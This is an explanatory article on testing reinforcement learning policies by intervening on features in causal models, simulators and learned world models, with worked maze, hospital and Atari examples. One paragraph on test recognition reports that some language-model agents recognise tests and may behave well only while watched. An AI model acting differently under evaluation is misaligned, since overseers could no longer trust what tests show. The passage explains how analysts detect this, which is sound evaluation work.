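# Causal policy analysis: testing what a reinforcement learning policy would do in scenarios generated by a causal model

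## What causal policy analysis is, and the ideas it rests on

Causal policy analysis is a way to test an artificial agent after it has been trained by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts itself over many attempts to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, which is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network. An analyst puts the trained policy into hypothetical scenarios generated by a causal model, records what it does, and compares that with what people who know the domain expect.

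This analysis is useful because a high score does not show what the policy responds to. If an incidental feature of the training environment always accompanies the right action, a policy that follows that feature earns as much reward as one that follows the relevant feature. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a technical report from the AI company DeepMind, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) built a small maze in which one agent found its reward in nearly every ordinary run by using the type of floor to choose its direction. The same problem occurs in larger systems. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learn through reinforcement learning when to search the web and when to run Python code. During training, factual questions required a search and came with an irrelevant pair of answer tags, while mathematics questions required code. When the researchers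 added the tags to the end of a mathematics question, the agent searched the web.

Observing a policy for longer does not expose this kind of fault. Suppose a driving policy always brakes when the car ahead slows down. It may be responding to the slowing or to the other car's brake light, and as long as the light comes on whenever the car slows, the policy behaves the same way in either case. A single run in which the car slows with a broken brake light can reveal which one the policy is responding to, which no number of runs with a working light can do.

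Before the test, the analyst writes down an expectation, which states what the policy should do, should not do, or should be unaffected by. For example, a driving policy should brake for a slowing car whether or not its lights work. A scenario generator (a causal model or a simulator) then produces traffic with dead lights, and the analyst runs the policy in it. Any scenario where the policy's behaviour violates the expectation counts as a mismatch. The analyst must still diagnose each mismatch, since the fault may lie in the policy, in an unrealistic scenario, or in a wrong expectation.

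### Policies, rollouts and scores

In reinforcement learning, the state is everything about the environment at a given moment that affects what happens next. The observation is what the agent receives of the state, such as a camera image, and is usually incomplete. A rollout is one simulated run of a policy from a starting state to an end. At each step, the policy picks an action and the environment moves to a new state. Most steps involve chance, so one starting state can lead to many different rollouts. The usual way to grade a policy is to average the total reward over many rollouts, but this average doesn't show which features of the scene the actions depended on.

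In some settings, such as an intensive care ward, researchers can't run the policy to test it. They instead turn to off-policy evaluation, which uses data recorded under a different policy, such as the doctors' own decisions, to estimate how well the new one would do. This also gives an average score, but a less reliable one than running the policy would.

### Three kinds of causal question

A structural causal model is a set of equations in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and a noise term. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses a formal definition with four parts: the variables inside the model, the background variables outside it, one function for each variable inside the model, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The driving example needs three equations.

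- S = U₁. The car ahead slows (S = 1) or keeps its speed (S = 0). Say it slows in one run out of five.
- L = S × (1 − U₂). The brake light comes on when the car slows, unless the bulb has failed (U₂ = 1), which happens in one run out of a thousand.
- A = π(S, L). The policy π brakes (A = 1) or does not.

The noise terms U₁ and U₂ stand for chance and for everything the modeller left out. The third equation is the policy, and the analyst wants to learn its form. Two candidates are A = S, which responds to the slowing car, and A = L, which responds to the light.

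The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about a causal model into three layers: association, intervention and counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues describe these as seeing, doing and imagining.

| Kind of question | Example about the driving policy | Answer if A = S | Answer if A = L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association: P(A = 1 \| L = 1) | In runs where the light is on, how often does the policy brake? | always | always |
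| Intervention: P(A = 1 \| do(L = 1)) | If the analyst forces the light on in every run, how often does the policy brake? | one run in five | always |
| Counterfactual | In this recorded run the car slowed, the light came on and the policy braked. Would it have braked had the light stayed dark? | yes | no |

The first row does not distinguish the two policies, because in ordinary traffic they act differently only when a car slows with a failed bulb. This happens once in 5,000 runs, and never in a simulator whose bulbs never fail. The second row shows the difference. Writing do(L = 1) means replacing the equation for the light with the constant 1, so that the light no longer depends on the car's speed. The car still slows in a fifth of the runs, and a policy that responds to the slowing brakes in exactly those runs. A question about what a policy does over many runs when the analyst sets a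 feature of the scenario is called an interventional query.

A counterfactual query concerns one observed case, and answering it takes three steps, which Pearl named abduction, action and prediction. The analyst first works out what the noise terms must have been. Here the car slowed and the light came on, so U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0. The analyst then changes the model, in this case by setting L = 0, and solves the equations again with the same noise. This changes only the light and keeps the traffic from the observed run, whereas an interventional query uses newly drawn traffic for every run.

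In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) divide the third layer into what-if questions and hindsight questions. A hockey player who asks "What if I had taken a shot instead of making a pass?" is asking a what-if question. Adding "I failed to score" before it makes it a hindsight question, because the failure is evidence about the circumstances. Schulte and Poupart find that a player who learns from his own experience can answer the what-if version from ordinary conditional probabilities, but still needs a causal model for the hindsight version. Counterfactual queries about a recorded case whose outcome is known are hindsight questions.

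Counterfactuals also need stronger assumptions. The driving example was built so that the facts of the run determine the noise exactly, which is rarely possible in real cases. A quantity is identifiable when every model consistent with the available data and the stated assumptions gives the same answer for it. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows that counterfactuals are often not identifiable. Two models can give the same result for every possible intervention but different answers about what would have happened to one patient. No data can distinguish between these models, so the modeller has to choose an assumption and defend it.

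### A model of the world and a model of the agent

Causal models enter this kind of testing in two places.

One use of a causal model is to simulate the world. The model generates the scenarios, and the policy is a single equation in it that can be replaced. Oberst and Sontag write a hospital treatment problem this way, with the patient's next condition as a function of the present condition, the treatment and noise, and the treatment as a function of the patient's history. Replacing the doctors' rule with the learned policy is an intervention on the treatment equation, and the model produces the course each patient would have taken under that policy. They tried this on simulated sepsis patients, with the aim of letting clinicians check a proposed policy case by case instead of relying on its average score.

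The other use of a causal model is to describe the agent's behaviour. The analyst builds it after testing the agent, to summarise the results. In Déletang and colleagues' method, the analyst chooses a few variables, such as whether the agent takes the left path, proposes which of them cause which, and estimates the probabilities by counting rollouts, with separate counts for rollouts that follow an intervention. A person can read the summary because it describes floors, doors and rewards and leaves out the neurons.

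If the model of the world is wrong, it can put the policy into situations that could not occur, where its behaviour may be of no interest. Errors in the model of the agent misdescribe behaviour that really took place, and more rollouts can correct them.

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) use an algorithm to find the summary. They add a small random shift to every action the policy takes, record the total reward, and fit a model with two variables, a cause Z and the reward Y. The fit is good when the simple model responds to the shifts in the same way as the full system. One of their policies had learned to swing a pendulum upright, and the method showed that it earned more reward when swinging clockwise than counterclockwise. A direct comparison of rewards from the two sides confirmed the gap, which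 was unexpected because the physics is mirror-symmetric and the starting positions were uniformly random. Nobody had to suspect the bias first, which is an advantage over a model drawn by hand. But the experiments shift only the policy's actions and don't alter the scene. They show which patterns of movement raise or lower the reward, but they would not show whether a driving policy responds to the brake light.

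### Rerunning a policy, and working from logs

A policy is unusually easy to experiment on because it is software. An analyst can copy it, return it to the same starting point, change one thing and run it again. A doctor cannot go back and try another treatment to see whether a patient who died would have lived, and a clinical trial gets around this only by comparing groups of different people.

Déletang and colleagues make this precise by writing the whole interaction as four functions that share one random seed ω:

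- world state: wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω)
- observation: oₜ = O(wₜ, ω)
- agent's memory: mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω)
- action: aₜ = A(mₜ, ω)

Once ω is fixed, nothing in the simulation is random. The analyst can rewind a run to any step, change the state there, and run the simulation forward again, or keep the starting conditions and change the seed to get a new run. The identification problem in the hospital case does not arise here, because the simulator records the noise that the analyst would otherwise have to infer.

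Déletang and colleagues point out that analysts don't always have this convenience. There may be no realistic simulation, as with an agent that acts in the physical world, or the analyst may have only limited use of one, as with proprietary technology. Often the analyst has only a log of decisions that somebody else made.

Logs can badly mislead an analyst. In a hypothetical clinic invented by Bareinboim and colleagues, physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else, and recovery depends on both age and treatment. In one version of the example, treatment 1 would cure 20% of patients if everyone received it and treatment 0 would cure 40%, but the clinic's records show recovery rates of 25% for treatment 1 and zero for treatment 0. The records reverse the ranking because age affects both which treatment patients get and whether they recover. Statisticians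 call such a common cause a confounder. According to Schulte and Poupart, the danger arises when the decision-maker who produced the logs saw something that the learner does not. An analyst who sets a feature's value directly avoids this problem, because nothing else then determines that value.

With logs alone, researchers can still fit a model of the environment to the data and simulate the policy in it. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) did this for a sepsis policy, using 20,090 intensive care admissions, and compared the simulated courses with the actual medical records. One concern was with the policy, which recommended restarting large doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for a patient who was recovering well after heart surgery. Another was with the fitted model, which predicted that patients would leave intensive care within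 four hours of receiving vasopressors. Clinicians found this implausible. When the scenario generator is learned from the same logs as the policy, the simulations test both at once, and a policy may look aggressive only because it learned from a model in which aggressive treatment does no harm.

### Names for the practice

"Causal policy analysis" is not a settled term for testing reinforcement learning policies in scenarios generated by a causal model. It can also refer to the study of government policy. Economists use it for the study of economic policy, as in Heckman and Pinto's *The Econometric Model for Causal Policy Analysis* (2022), and *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) uses it in the heading of a chapter on how opinion on Twitter influenced political decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

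The practice took shape around 2019 and 2020 under other names. Oberst's MIT master's thesis, *Counterfactual policy introspection using structural causal models* (2019), presented it as a way of "debugging" models and policies with the help of domain experts. DeepMind called it causal analysis of agent behaviour, and Ji and colleagues called it trajectory inspection. The methods differ considerably. DeepMind's analysts had a simulator and could intervene at will. Oberst's procedure holds a patient's inferred noise fixed to answer a counterfactual query, which requires assumptions that data cannot check. Ji and colleagues chose to avoid those assumptions. Their rollouts draw new chance events from the patient's recorded state onward, so the question is interventional even though the case is real.

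Causal reinforcement learning is a way of building agents, while causal policy analysis tests an existing policy, however it was trained. Bareinboim and colleagues use the name "causal reinforcement learning" for a programme in which the agent itself holds a causal model of its environment and uses it to learn from less data and with fewer failures when conditions change. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a small demonstration with CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The state has four physical variables, and the experimenters added eight more that revealed the best action during training but were pure noise at test time. An ordinary agent learned to rely on both sets. The "causal" agent used only the four physical variables because its designers had built it to ignore the others, which they could do only because they already knew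 which variables were shortcuts. Analysts testing an existing policy also need some idea of what it might be relying on, and Déletang and colleagues consider coming up with the right hypotheses and experiments the main challenge of their method.

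## How a causal model generates scenarios, and when they are valid

To test whether a policy relies on some feature, an analyst needs scenarios in which that feature differs and the rest of the scene still makes sense. Suppose the policy drives a car and the feature is rain. If the analyst only adds raindrops to the camera image, the tyres grip as well as before, so braking as late as on a dry day is not a mistake. Real rain wets the road and lengthens the stopping distance. A fair test includes these effects and leaves unchanged anything rain does not affect, such as the number of lanes.

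An intervention in a causal model replaces only one equation, so it can change variables downstream of the intervention but not those upstream. Schulte and Poupart illustrate the upstream case with visits to the doctor. People who visit the doctor are more often ill than people who don't, but making somebody go does not make them ill, so P(illness | do(visit)) equals P(illness). A generator that only copied the correlations in its data would include too many sick people when testing the effect of extra visits.

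### Three tests with one name

A request to "test the policy on low blood pressure" can mean at least three things. The following example is invented, and its numbers are not medical data. A hospital policy decides whether to start treatment based on a patient's blood pressure and lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen). Both measurements depend on how severe the illness is, which the policy does not observe.

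- The illness is severe with probability 0.2 and otherwise mild.
- Blood pressure is low with probability 0.7 in severe cases and 0.1 in mild ones.
- Lactate is high with probability 0.8 in severe cases and 0.1 in mild ones.
- Given the severity S, pressure and lactate are independent, so neither affects the other.

The analyst could select the patients who happen to have low pressure. Low pressure is a sign of severe illness, so this group is sicker than average and its lactate is higher:

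- P(low) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22
- P(severe | low) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 0.64
- P(high lactate | low) ≈ 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.1 ≈ 0.55

Alternatively, the analyst could set blood pressure to low in every patient. Severity does not depend on pressure, so 20% of patients are still severely ill, and P(high lactate | do(pressure = low)) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. If the analyst instead makes every patient severely ill, 80% have high lactate and 30% have normal blood pressure.

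| Test | Severely ill | Low pressure | High lactate | An expectation that it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select patients with low pressure | 64% | 100% | 55% | The policy should do well on the low-pressure patients whom the ward actually sees |
| do(pressure = low) | 20% | 100% | 24% | The policy should respond to low pressure itself, even when lactate is normal |
| do(S = severe) | 100% | 70% | 80% | The policy should treat more often when the illness is worse |

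Selecting patients by a variable's value, when the analyst should set that value instead, can hide a fault in the policy. For example, suppose a policy ignores blood pressure and treats whenever lactate is high. It treats 55% of the patients selected for low pressure and only 15% of those with normal pressure, so it appears to respond to pressure. When the analyst sets the pressure by intervention, the policy treats 24% of patients whether the pressure is low or normal, which reveals that the policy ignores it.

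The analyst also has to explain how an intervention could happen. A sedative might lower a patient's blood pressure without making the illness worse. A faulty cuff would lower the reading but not the pressure itself, and clinicians might then want the policy to wait for a second measurement. The policy is expected to behave in opposite ways in these two tests, so the analyst has to decide whether to set the pressure or the reading before anyone writes down what the policy should do.

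### Simulators and expert graphs

The hospital example assumed a correct model. Real generators come from four main sources, each with its typical errors.

| Source | How the analyst changes a feature | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with editable state | Overwrites a value inside the program | The program's rules differ from those of the real world |
| Graph drawn by experts | Replaces one variable's equation | A missing or reversed arrow |
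| Model fitted to logs | Replaces one equation among those estimated from records | A hidden common cause, or too few records near the scenario |
| Learned world model | Edits an image or a sequence of actions, and a neural network predicts what follows | Plausible but wrong predictions where training data were thin |

With a simulator, the consequences of a change come almost free. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt Amidar, an Atari game that resembles Pac-Man, so that they could edit it. The player moves around a grid of 88 line segments, which five enemies patrol, and scores the first time it walks along each segment. A researcher can fill in a segment, move the player or remove an enemy, and the program draws the screen from the edited state. The agent sees only pixels, but the pixels agree with one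 another. (Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games, gives analysts the same kind of control.)

Edits can still produce invalid scenarios. Déletang and colleagues point out that an analyst can set variables freely only if they are logically independent. "Number of enemies" and "position of the fifth enemy" are not independent, because the fifth enemy has no position when there are only four. An edit in the middle of a run can also contradict what an agent with a memory remembers. For example, Déletang and colleagues' simulator can make a lava tile appear beside the agent, which the environment would never do by itself. Witty and colleagues avoided this conflict by making all their edits to the board before play began.

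When there is no simulator, people who know the domain can draw the causal graph, and the analyst attaches probabilities to it. The hospital example is a model of this kind, and it may be missing an arrow from blood pressure to lactate, since low blood pressure can starve tissues of oxygen and so raise lactate. If that arrow belongs in the graph, do(pressure = low) should produce more patients with high lactate than the 24% calculated above, and the analyst has been testing the policy on patients who look too healthy. The omission does not affect the share of patients with high lactate under do(S = severe), provided the modeller has the overall rate of high lactate in severe cases right. Because a graph error can invalidate some tests without affecting others, the experts' time is best spent checking which arrows should lead out of the variable the analyst plans to change. The experts can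 also leave out a variable, in which case no test will vary it.

How well a model predicts may be a poor guide to whether its causal graph is correct. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) covers 1,240 runs of six kinds of learned model, five of which used a causal graph that an algorithm had discovered from data. In the test furthest from the training conditions, worse graphs went with worse predictions, at a correlation of +0.59. But the correlation was +0.69 for the sixth kind of model, which used no graph, so errors in the graph cannot explain its worse predictions. Data that led the algorithm to a wrong graph may also have been hard to learn from in other ways. The analyst therefore has to check an arrow in the graph directly, by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the supposed effect changes.

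### Models fitted to records

Suppose now that the invented hospital keeps records of pressure and lactate but not of severity. The records show high lactate in 55% of patients with low pressure and in 15% of the others. A modeller who draws an arrow from pressure to lactate can fit these figures perfectly. Under do(pressure = low), the fitted generator then produces high lactate in 55% of patients, but the correct figure is 24%. Collecting more records would not correct this error, because the estimate would stay near 55%.

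Severity is a confounder here, as age was in the clinic example, where the records reversed the ranking of two treatments. Logs of other people's decisions often leave out confounders. In an example from Schulte and Poupart, recordings of human drivers include the speeds and positions of the other cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the drivers were watching. Doctors also see things that never reach the patient's file. Missing confounders are less of a risk in records of Go games, since both players see the whole board.

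Even when severity is recorded, an intervention can make the test depend heavily on a small part of the data. Mild cases with low pressure make up 8% of the invented hospital's patients but 80% of the test scenarios under do(pressure = low). If the generator must also predict how these patients respond to treatment, most of the test depends on the outcomes of that 8%, and perhaps on treatments that few of them received.

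The same gaps limit how well records can validate a simulator built by other means. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) study simulators that imitate a real process, such as a patient's physiology. They count such a "twin" as correct if it produces the same distribution of outcomes as reality would for essentially every starting condition and every sequence of actions. No number of ordinary records can establish this, because they show only what followed the treatment each patient got, not what would have followed a different one. A randomised trial could supply the missing evidence because it assigns treatments by chance.

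Records can still show that a twin is wrong. Suppose that 80% of a group of patients received a drug and 70% of those recovered. Nobody knows how the remaining 20% would have done on the drug. If everyone had received it, the recovery rate would have been between 56% (0.8 × 0.7, if none of the remaining patients recovered) and 76% (if all of them did). Setting aside sampling error, a twin that predicts 90% is wrong, whatever hidden causes influenced the doctors' decisions. This reasoning goes back to the econometrician Charles Manski. Cornish and colleagues extend it to sequences of treatments and apply it to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body.

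The gap between the two limits equals the share of patients who did not get the drug. The check is therefore precise for treatments that doctors nearly always give, but can detect almost no errors for those they seldom give. When a policy departs from the doctors' habits, it relies on the twin's predictions where the records provide the least evidence for testing them, so a twin that passes the check may still be wrong about that policy.

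### Learned world models

A world model here is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what happens next, often as video, given the current scene and a sequence of actions. An analyst can use it to test a policy in scenes that would be laborious to program, without writing equations or building virtual objects.

The Gemini Robotics team at Google DeepMind tried this with two-armed robots in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They took a camera image of an ordinary table scene and made one change with an image editor: a different background, a soft toy added as a distraction, or a new object for the robot to handle. A version of the video model Veo filled in the robot's other camera views. Another version then generated eight seconds of video in response to the policy's actions, and people marked each video as a success or a failure. The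 team also rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects, and ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots across the whole project.

For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the video model correctly ranked the kinds of change by how much they reduced success: distracting toys least, a new background more, and a new object to handle most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. The videos also suggested why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar object, a banana. In another scene, the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" made the robot's gripper touch a person's hand, and the team reproduced this with real props. However, the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, and in at least one video an object appeared from nowhere.

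Other world models instead overestimate how well a policy will do. *WorldGym* (2025) added random noise to a robot policy's actions and found that its world model greatly overestimated the noisy versions' performance, although it still ranked them correctly. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this kind of optimism to the recordings, which are mostly of successful demonstrations. A network trained on few missed grasps may show the object rising with the gripper even when the grasp misses. When they altered recorded movements in 160 test cases, human judges found faulty interactions between robot and object in 48.12% of the generated videos. Further training against a learned detector of such faults reduced this to 6.25%. In a separate test on simulated tasks, the average error in predicted success rates was 7.08 percentage points, compared with 12.92 for a baseline. The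 detector uses only images, so it can miss faults that the camera angle hides.

These results suggest that a world model's rankings of policies are more trustworthy than the success rates it predicts. They also show why a good match with past recordings is weak evidence that the model can evaluate policies. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that the model must also predict the outcome correctly when a policy acts badly.

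Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on simulated control tasks and games and found that its errors clustered in situations that were rare in the training data. Some predictions barely changed when the researchers shuffled the actions. In Pong, a ball that had left play could jump back into it. When shown an unfamiliar maze, the model could put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze it had seen in training. This error is the most troublesome of the three for a causal test. If it occurred after an analyst moved a wall, the analyst would be watching the policy in a scene without that change, with no warning that it was missing.

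Hansen and Wang offer some warning signs that can be checked without knowing the right answer. One is how far the results disagree when the same prediction is run several times with different random seeds. An analyst could use this to flag doubtful scenarios, but a causal test often asks for unusual combinations on purpose, so the flags may fall on the scenarios of most interest. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that a rollout can remain coherent and still be causally false when the action is far from the behaviour in the training data. When two rollouts are compared, both can look plausible while differing in background factors that nobody meant to change, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes. For questions about one recorded case, *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that training on what actually happened is not enough, however much data there is.

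The first action in a rollout is less exposed to these errors, because the policy chooses it from the edited scene before the world model has predicted any consequences. If the robot immediately turns towards the banana, that result hardly depends on how well the world model predicts physics. A later result, such as the robot dropping the brush after seven seconds, depends on the world model as much as on the policy.

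### States that could never arise

In the hospital example, forcing the pressure low creates no new kind of patient. Every combination of severity, pressure and lactate already occurs, and the intervention only changes how common each one is. Other interventions produce states that the policy could never have met. Witty and colleagues sort states by how a policy could come to be in them:

- **On-policy states** are those that the policy itself visits from a normal start, with more than a negligible probability.
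- **Off-policy states** are those that some other policy could reach from a normal start but this one does not.
- **Unreachable states** are those that no policy reaches from a normal start, although the environment's rules still determine what would happen next.

They give the example of a small grid in which every move takes the agent one column to the right. The agent can't reach the squares directly above its starting square, but if it were placed on one, it could still walk to the goal.

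An Amidar game always begins with an empty grid, so a game that begins with one segment already filled is unreachable too. Although the filled segment leaves the agent at least as close to finishing the level, it cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude in one comparison. In wider tests, the researchers filled one to four segments or moved the player's starting point, and the agent mostly stood still, often losing without covering any segments. The altered games were not too hard, since agents trained with filled segments earned 77% of the ordinary agent's usual reward and agents trained with random starting points earned 90%.

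One objection is that this failure doesn't matter, because the game never starts this way and the agent will never lose a point from it. Training shaped the network's behaviour through the states it visited, and its behaviour elsewhere is a by-product. If every unreachable state counts, an analyst who keeps looking will presumably find a failure in any policy. Witty and colleagues accept part of this objection. They do not expect an agent to cope with random pixels, and their definition excludes such images because the game's rules do not apply to them. They also advise analysts to match their changes to the variation they expect in deployment.

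There are also arguments for testing an agent in states it cannot reach. An agent that has memorised the best action for every reachable state would pass any test limited to those states, but few people would say it had learned anything general. An outside evaluator may also not know which states the agent met in training, and can be certain only that the unreachable ones are new. *Explore-Go* (2024) gives a further reason. In its example, the background colour happens to be correlated with the right action in the states that a good policy visits. A policy that learns to follow the colour is likely to fail when the colour is new, and also in reachable states where the old colours go with different actions. Failure in an unreachable state can therefore reveal a fault that can also cause harm in reachable ones.

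The second argument is stronger when the goal is to find out what a policy responds to. It does not help estimate how often the policy will fail, because a state that never occurs adds nothing to the failure rate. Whether a state is reachable also depends on the environment. A slowing car with a dead brake light is unreachable in a simulator whose bulbs never fail, but ordinary on real roads. An analyst who finds a failure in an unreachable state should therefore look for a version of it that could occur in deployment. If there is none, and the analyst finds no related fault in reachable states, the failure deserves little weight.

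### Realism and test recognition

Even when a scenario is possible, editing can leave traces in the image that the policy responds to. If an image editor adds a toy to the table and also blurs the table's edge, the robot may be reacting to the blur. One precaution is to pass some scenes through the same editor without changing their content and check whether the policy behaves as it did before. Rebuilding a sample of the scenes with real objects, as the Gemini Robotics team did, is a stronger check but takes much more work.

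The problem goes further with language-model agents, because work from 2025 and 2026 indicates that some of them can recognise a test. Such an agent may behave well only while it is being tested. Whether a scenario looks like a test is therefore another variable that may influence the action. A generator that doesn't account for this gives the variable the same value in every scenario, so comparing those scenarios cannot reveal its effect. To find the effect, the analyst has to vary how realistic the scenario looks while keeping the task the same, or compare the agent's behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in real use.

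## Changing one feature of a scenario and observing the policy

The most direct way to find out whether a policy depends on a feature is to set that feature by force, run the policy many times and count what it does. Déletang and colleagues showed how to do this in six small grid worlds. The analyst received a finished agent and knew nothing about its training, as an outside tester might. The analyst first changed things in test environments and watched how the agent behaved, to find out which questions were worth asking. The analyst then built a causal summary from counts of rollouts with and without interventions, as described earlier, queried it, and checked the answers by running the simulator again.

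Most of the tests used 1,000 rollouts. The analyst adds one to the count of every possible outcome before estimating a probability, so no estimate is exactly 0 or 1. If an agent turned left in each of 250 runs, for example, the estimate would be 251/252, or 0.996. This figure recurs throughout the results and probably means that the agent never failed in those runs. Déletang and colleagues gave no confidence intervals, and they warn that a limited sample can make a failure look less likely than it is. Sampling error hardly affects the large differences below, since an estimate near 0.5 from 250 runs has a standard error of about 0.03.

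### A reward pill and a misleading floor

The earlier maze with two kinds of floor is shaped like a T. The agent walks up a corridor and turns left or right, and a reward pill lies at one end. In ordinary mazes, the pill is always on one side when the floor is grass and on the other when it is sand, so the floor reveals the pill's position. Agent A trained only in these mazes, while agent B trained in mazes with all four combinations of floor and pill position.

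To tell them apart, the analyst started from an ordinary maze and decided at random whether to move the pill to the other end, without changing the floor. In a second test, the analyst changed the floor at random instead.

| Query | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill is on the left (observed) | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes left under do(pill = left) | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right under do(pill = right) | 0.473 | 0.996 |
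| Goes to the usual grass side under do(floor = grass) | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Goes to the usual sand side under do(floor = sand) | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Write T for the end the agent reaches, R for the pill's position and F for the floor. The first two rows then come from two formulas that differ only in the last factor:

- P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f | R = left)
- P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f)

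In ordinary mazes, a pill on the left always comes with the same floor, so the first sum has only one term. When the analyst places the pill, each floor keeps its overall probability of about one half, so the floor indicates the wrong side in about half the mazes. Agent A follows the floor and misses the pill in those mazes. Ordinary runs contain no such mazes, so they don't provide the data needed to calculate the second formula.

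Moving the pill shows that agent A does not respond to it, but doesn't show what the agent responds to instead. The second test does, but the analyst could run it only after suspecting that the agent responds to the floor. Agent B's figures in the last two rows are close to one half because agent B went to the pill, whose position no longer depended on the floor.

### A push halfway through a run

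An analyst can also intervene on the agent's own position. In another T-shaped maze, a tile of grass or sand at the start indicates which way to turn at the end of a wide corridor. The agent sees only one square around itself, so the tile is out of sight by the time it has to turn. One of the two agents had a memory layer. The agent without one still reached the correct end with probability 0.990 after a grass tile and 0.977 after a sand tile. It walked along the wall on the side of the coming turn, so its position stored the direction.

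Near the end of the corridor, the analyst pushed each agent to the opposite wall and let it continue. The agent with memory walked back and reached the correct end with probability 0.996, whether the tile had been grass or sand. The agent without memory reached the correct end with probability 0.107 after grass and 0.004 after sand. An agent that had only lost track of the tile would have scored about 0.5. The much lower figures show that the agent without memory followed whichever wall it was near, and that the push had falsified its only record of the tile, which was its position.

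The query here is P(T = left | do(P = right), F = grass), where P is the agent's position. The analyst intervenes to set the position but only selects the runs that began with grass. This selection doesn't confound the result because the environment assigned the tile at random, so nothing could have influenced both the tile and the agent's choice.

Using the wall as a memory is harmless in an empty corridor but would be a fault in a robot that people sometimes bump into. The experiment shows which strategy the agent uses, but someone who knows where the agent will work has to judge whether that strategy is acceptable.

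### The effect along one path

The third experiment examines how a feature affects the outcome. A room contains a key, and a reward lies behind a door that is open in some runs and closed in others. Agent A trained with both open and closed doors, while agent B trained only with closed ones. A gets the reward with probability 0.977 and B with probability 0.991, so their scores hardly distinguish them. The analyst wants to know whether the door's state affects the reward by changing whether the agent picks up the key.

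Ordinary runs are misleading here. Agent A gets the reward with probability 0.974 when it has picked up the key and 0.989 when it hasn't, as if the key were useless. But agent A tends to leave the key only when the door is already open. Forcing the choice gives a different picture:

| Query | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the key under do(door = closed) | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Picks up the key under do(door = open) | 0.513 | 0.996 |
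| Gets the reward under do(key = yes) | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Gets the reward under do(key = no) | 0.497 | 0.334 |

To measure the whole path from door to key to reward, the analyst chains the two links together. With D for the door, K for the key and R = 1 for getting the reward, the formula is

f(d) = Σ_k P(R = 1 | do(K = k)) × P(K = k | do(D = d))

For agent A, f(closed) = 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 = 0.978, and f(open) = 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744. The effect along the path is the difference, 0.234. For agent B it is 0.001.

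Because the agent either has the key or doesn't, this difference equals the product of the two separate effects. For agent A, closing the door raises the chance of taking the key by 0.485, and having the key raises the chance of the reward by 0.482, so the product is 0.234. Having the key raises the chance of the reward more for agent B (0.659), but agent B collects the key whether it needs it or not. The door changes its chance of taking the key by only 0.002, so the product is almost zero.

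Agent A's success rate with an open door is 0.995. The value f(open) = 0.744 is lower because the formula combines the agent's habits in open-door runs with success rates averaged over open and closed doors. It therefore describes an agent that acts as though the door were open when it may be shut. This keeps only the part of the door's effect that passes through the key and leaves out the direct benefit of being able to walk straight through an open door.

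### Editing Atari games

Toybox, the set of rebuilt Atari games, contains Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. A researcher can pause a game, edit its state and resume, which was not practical with the original programs running in an emulator.

*TOYBOX* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) used this tool to test a trained agent the way software is tested before it is accepted. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The paper set three requirements: the agent should quickly remove any single remaining brick, return the ball whatever its starting angle, and quickly open tunnels through the wall. Tunneling is a well-known strategy in which the ball slips through a gap and bounces along the top of the wall, clearing many bricks at once. The DeepMind researchers who introduced Atari-playing agents had suggested in 2015 that their agent learned it.

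Foley and colleagues tested one agent trained for 10 million steps and another trained for 50 million, with 30 trials in each condition. Each trial gave the agent one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play. For the second requirement, they varied the ball's launch angle in steps of 5 degrees, giving 72 starting conditions. Both agents coped with many angles they had probably never met in training, though their scores varied widely. They scored nothing when the ball launched horizontally, but the scenario made scoring impossible because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounced between the side walls forever. Near-vertical launches did reveal a weakness in the agent, which sometimes kept the ball bouncing straight up and down on the middle of the paddle without losing it or making progress.

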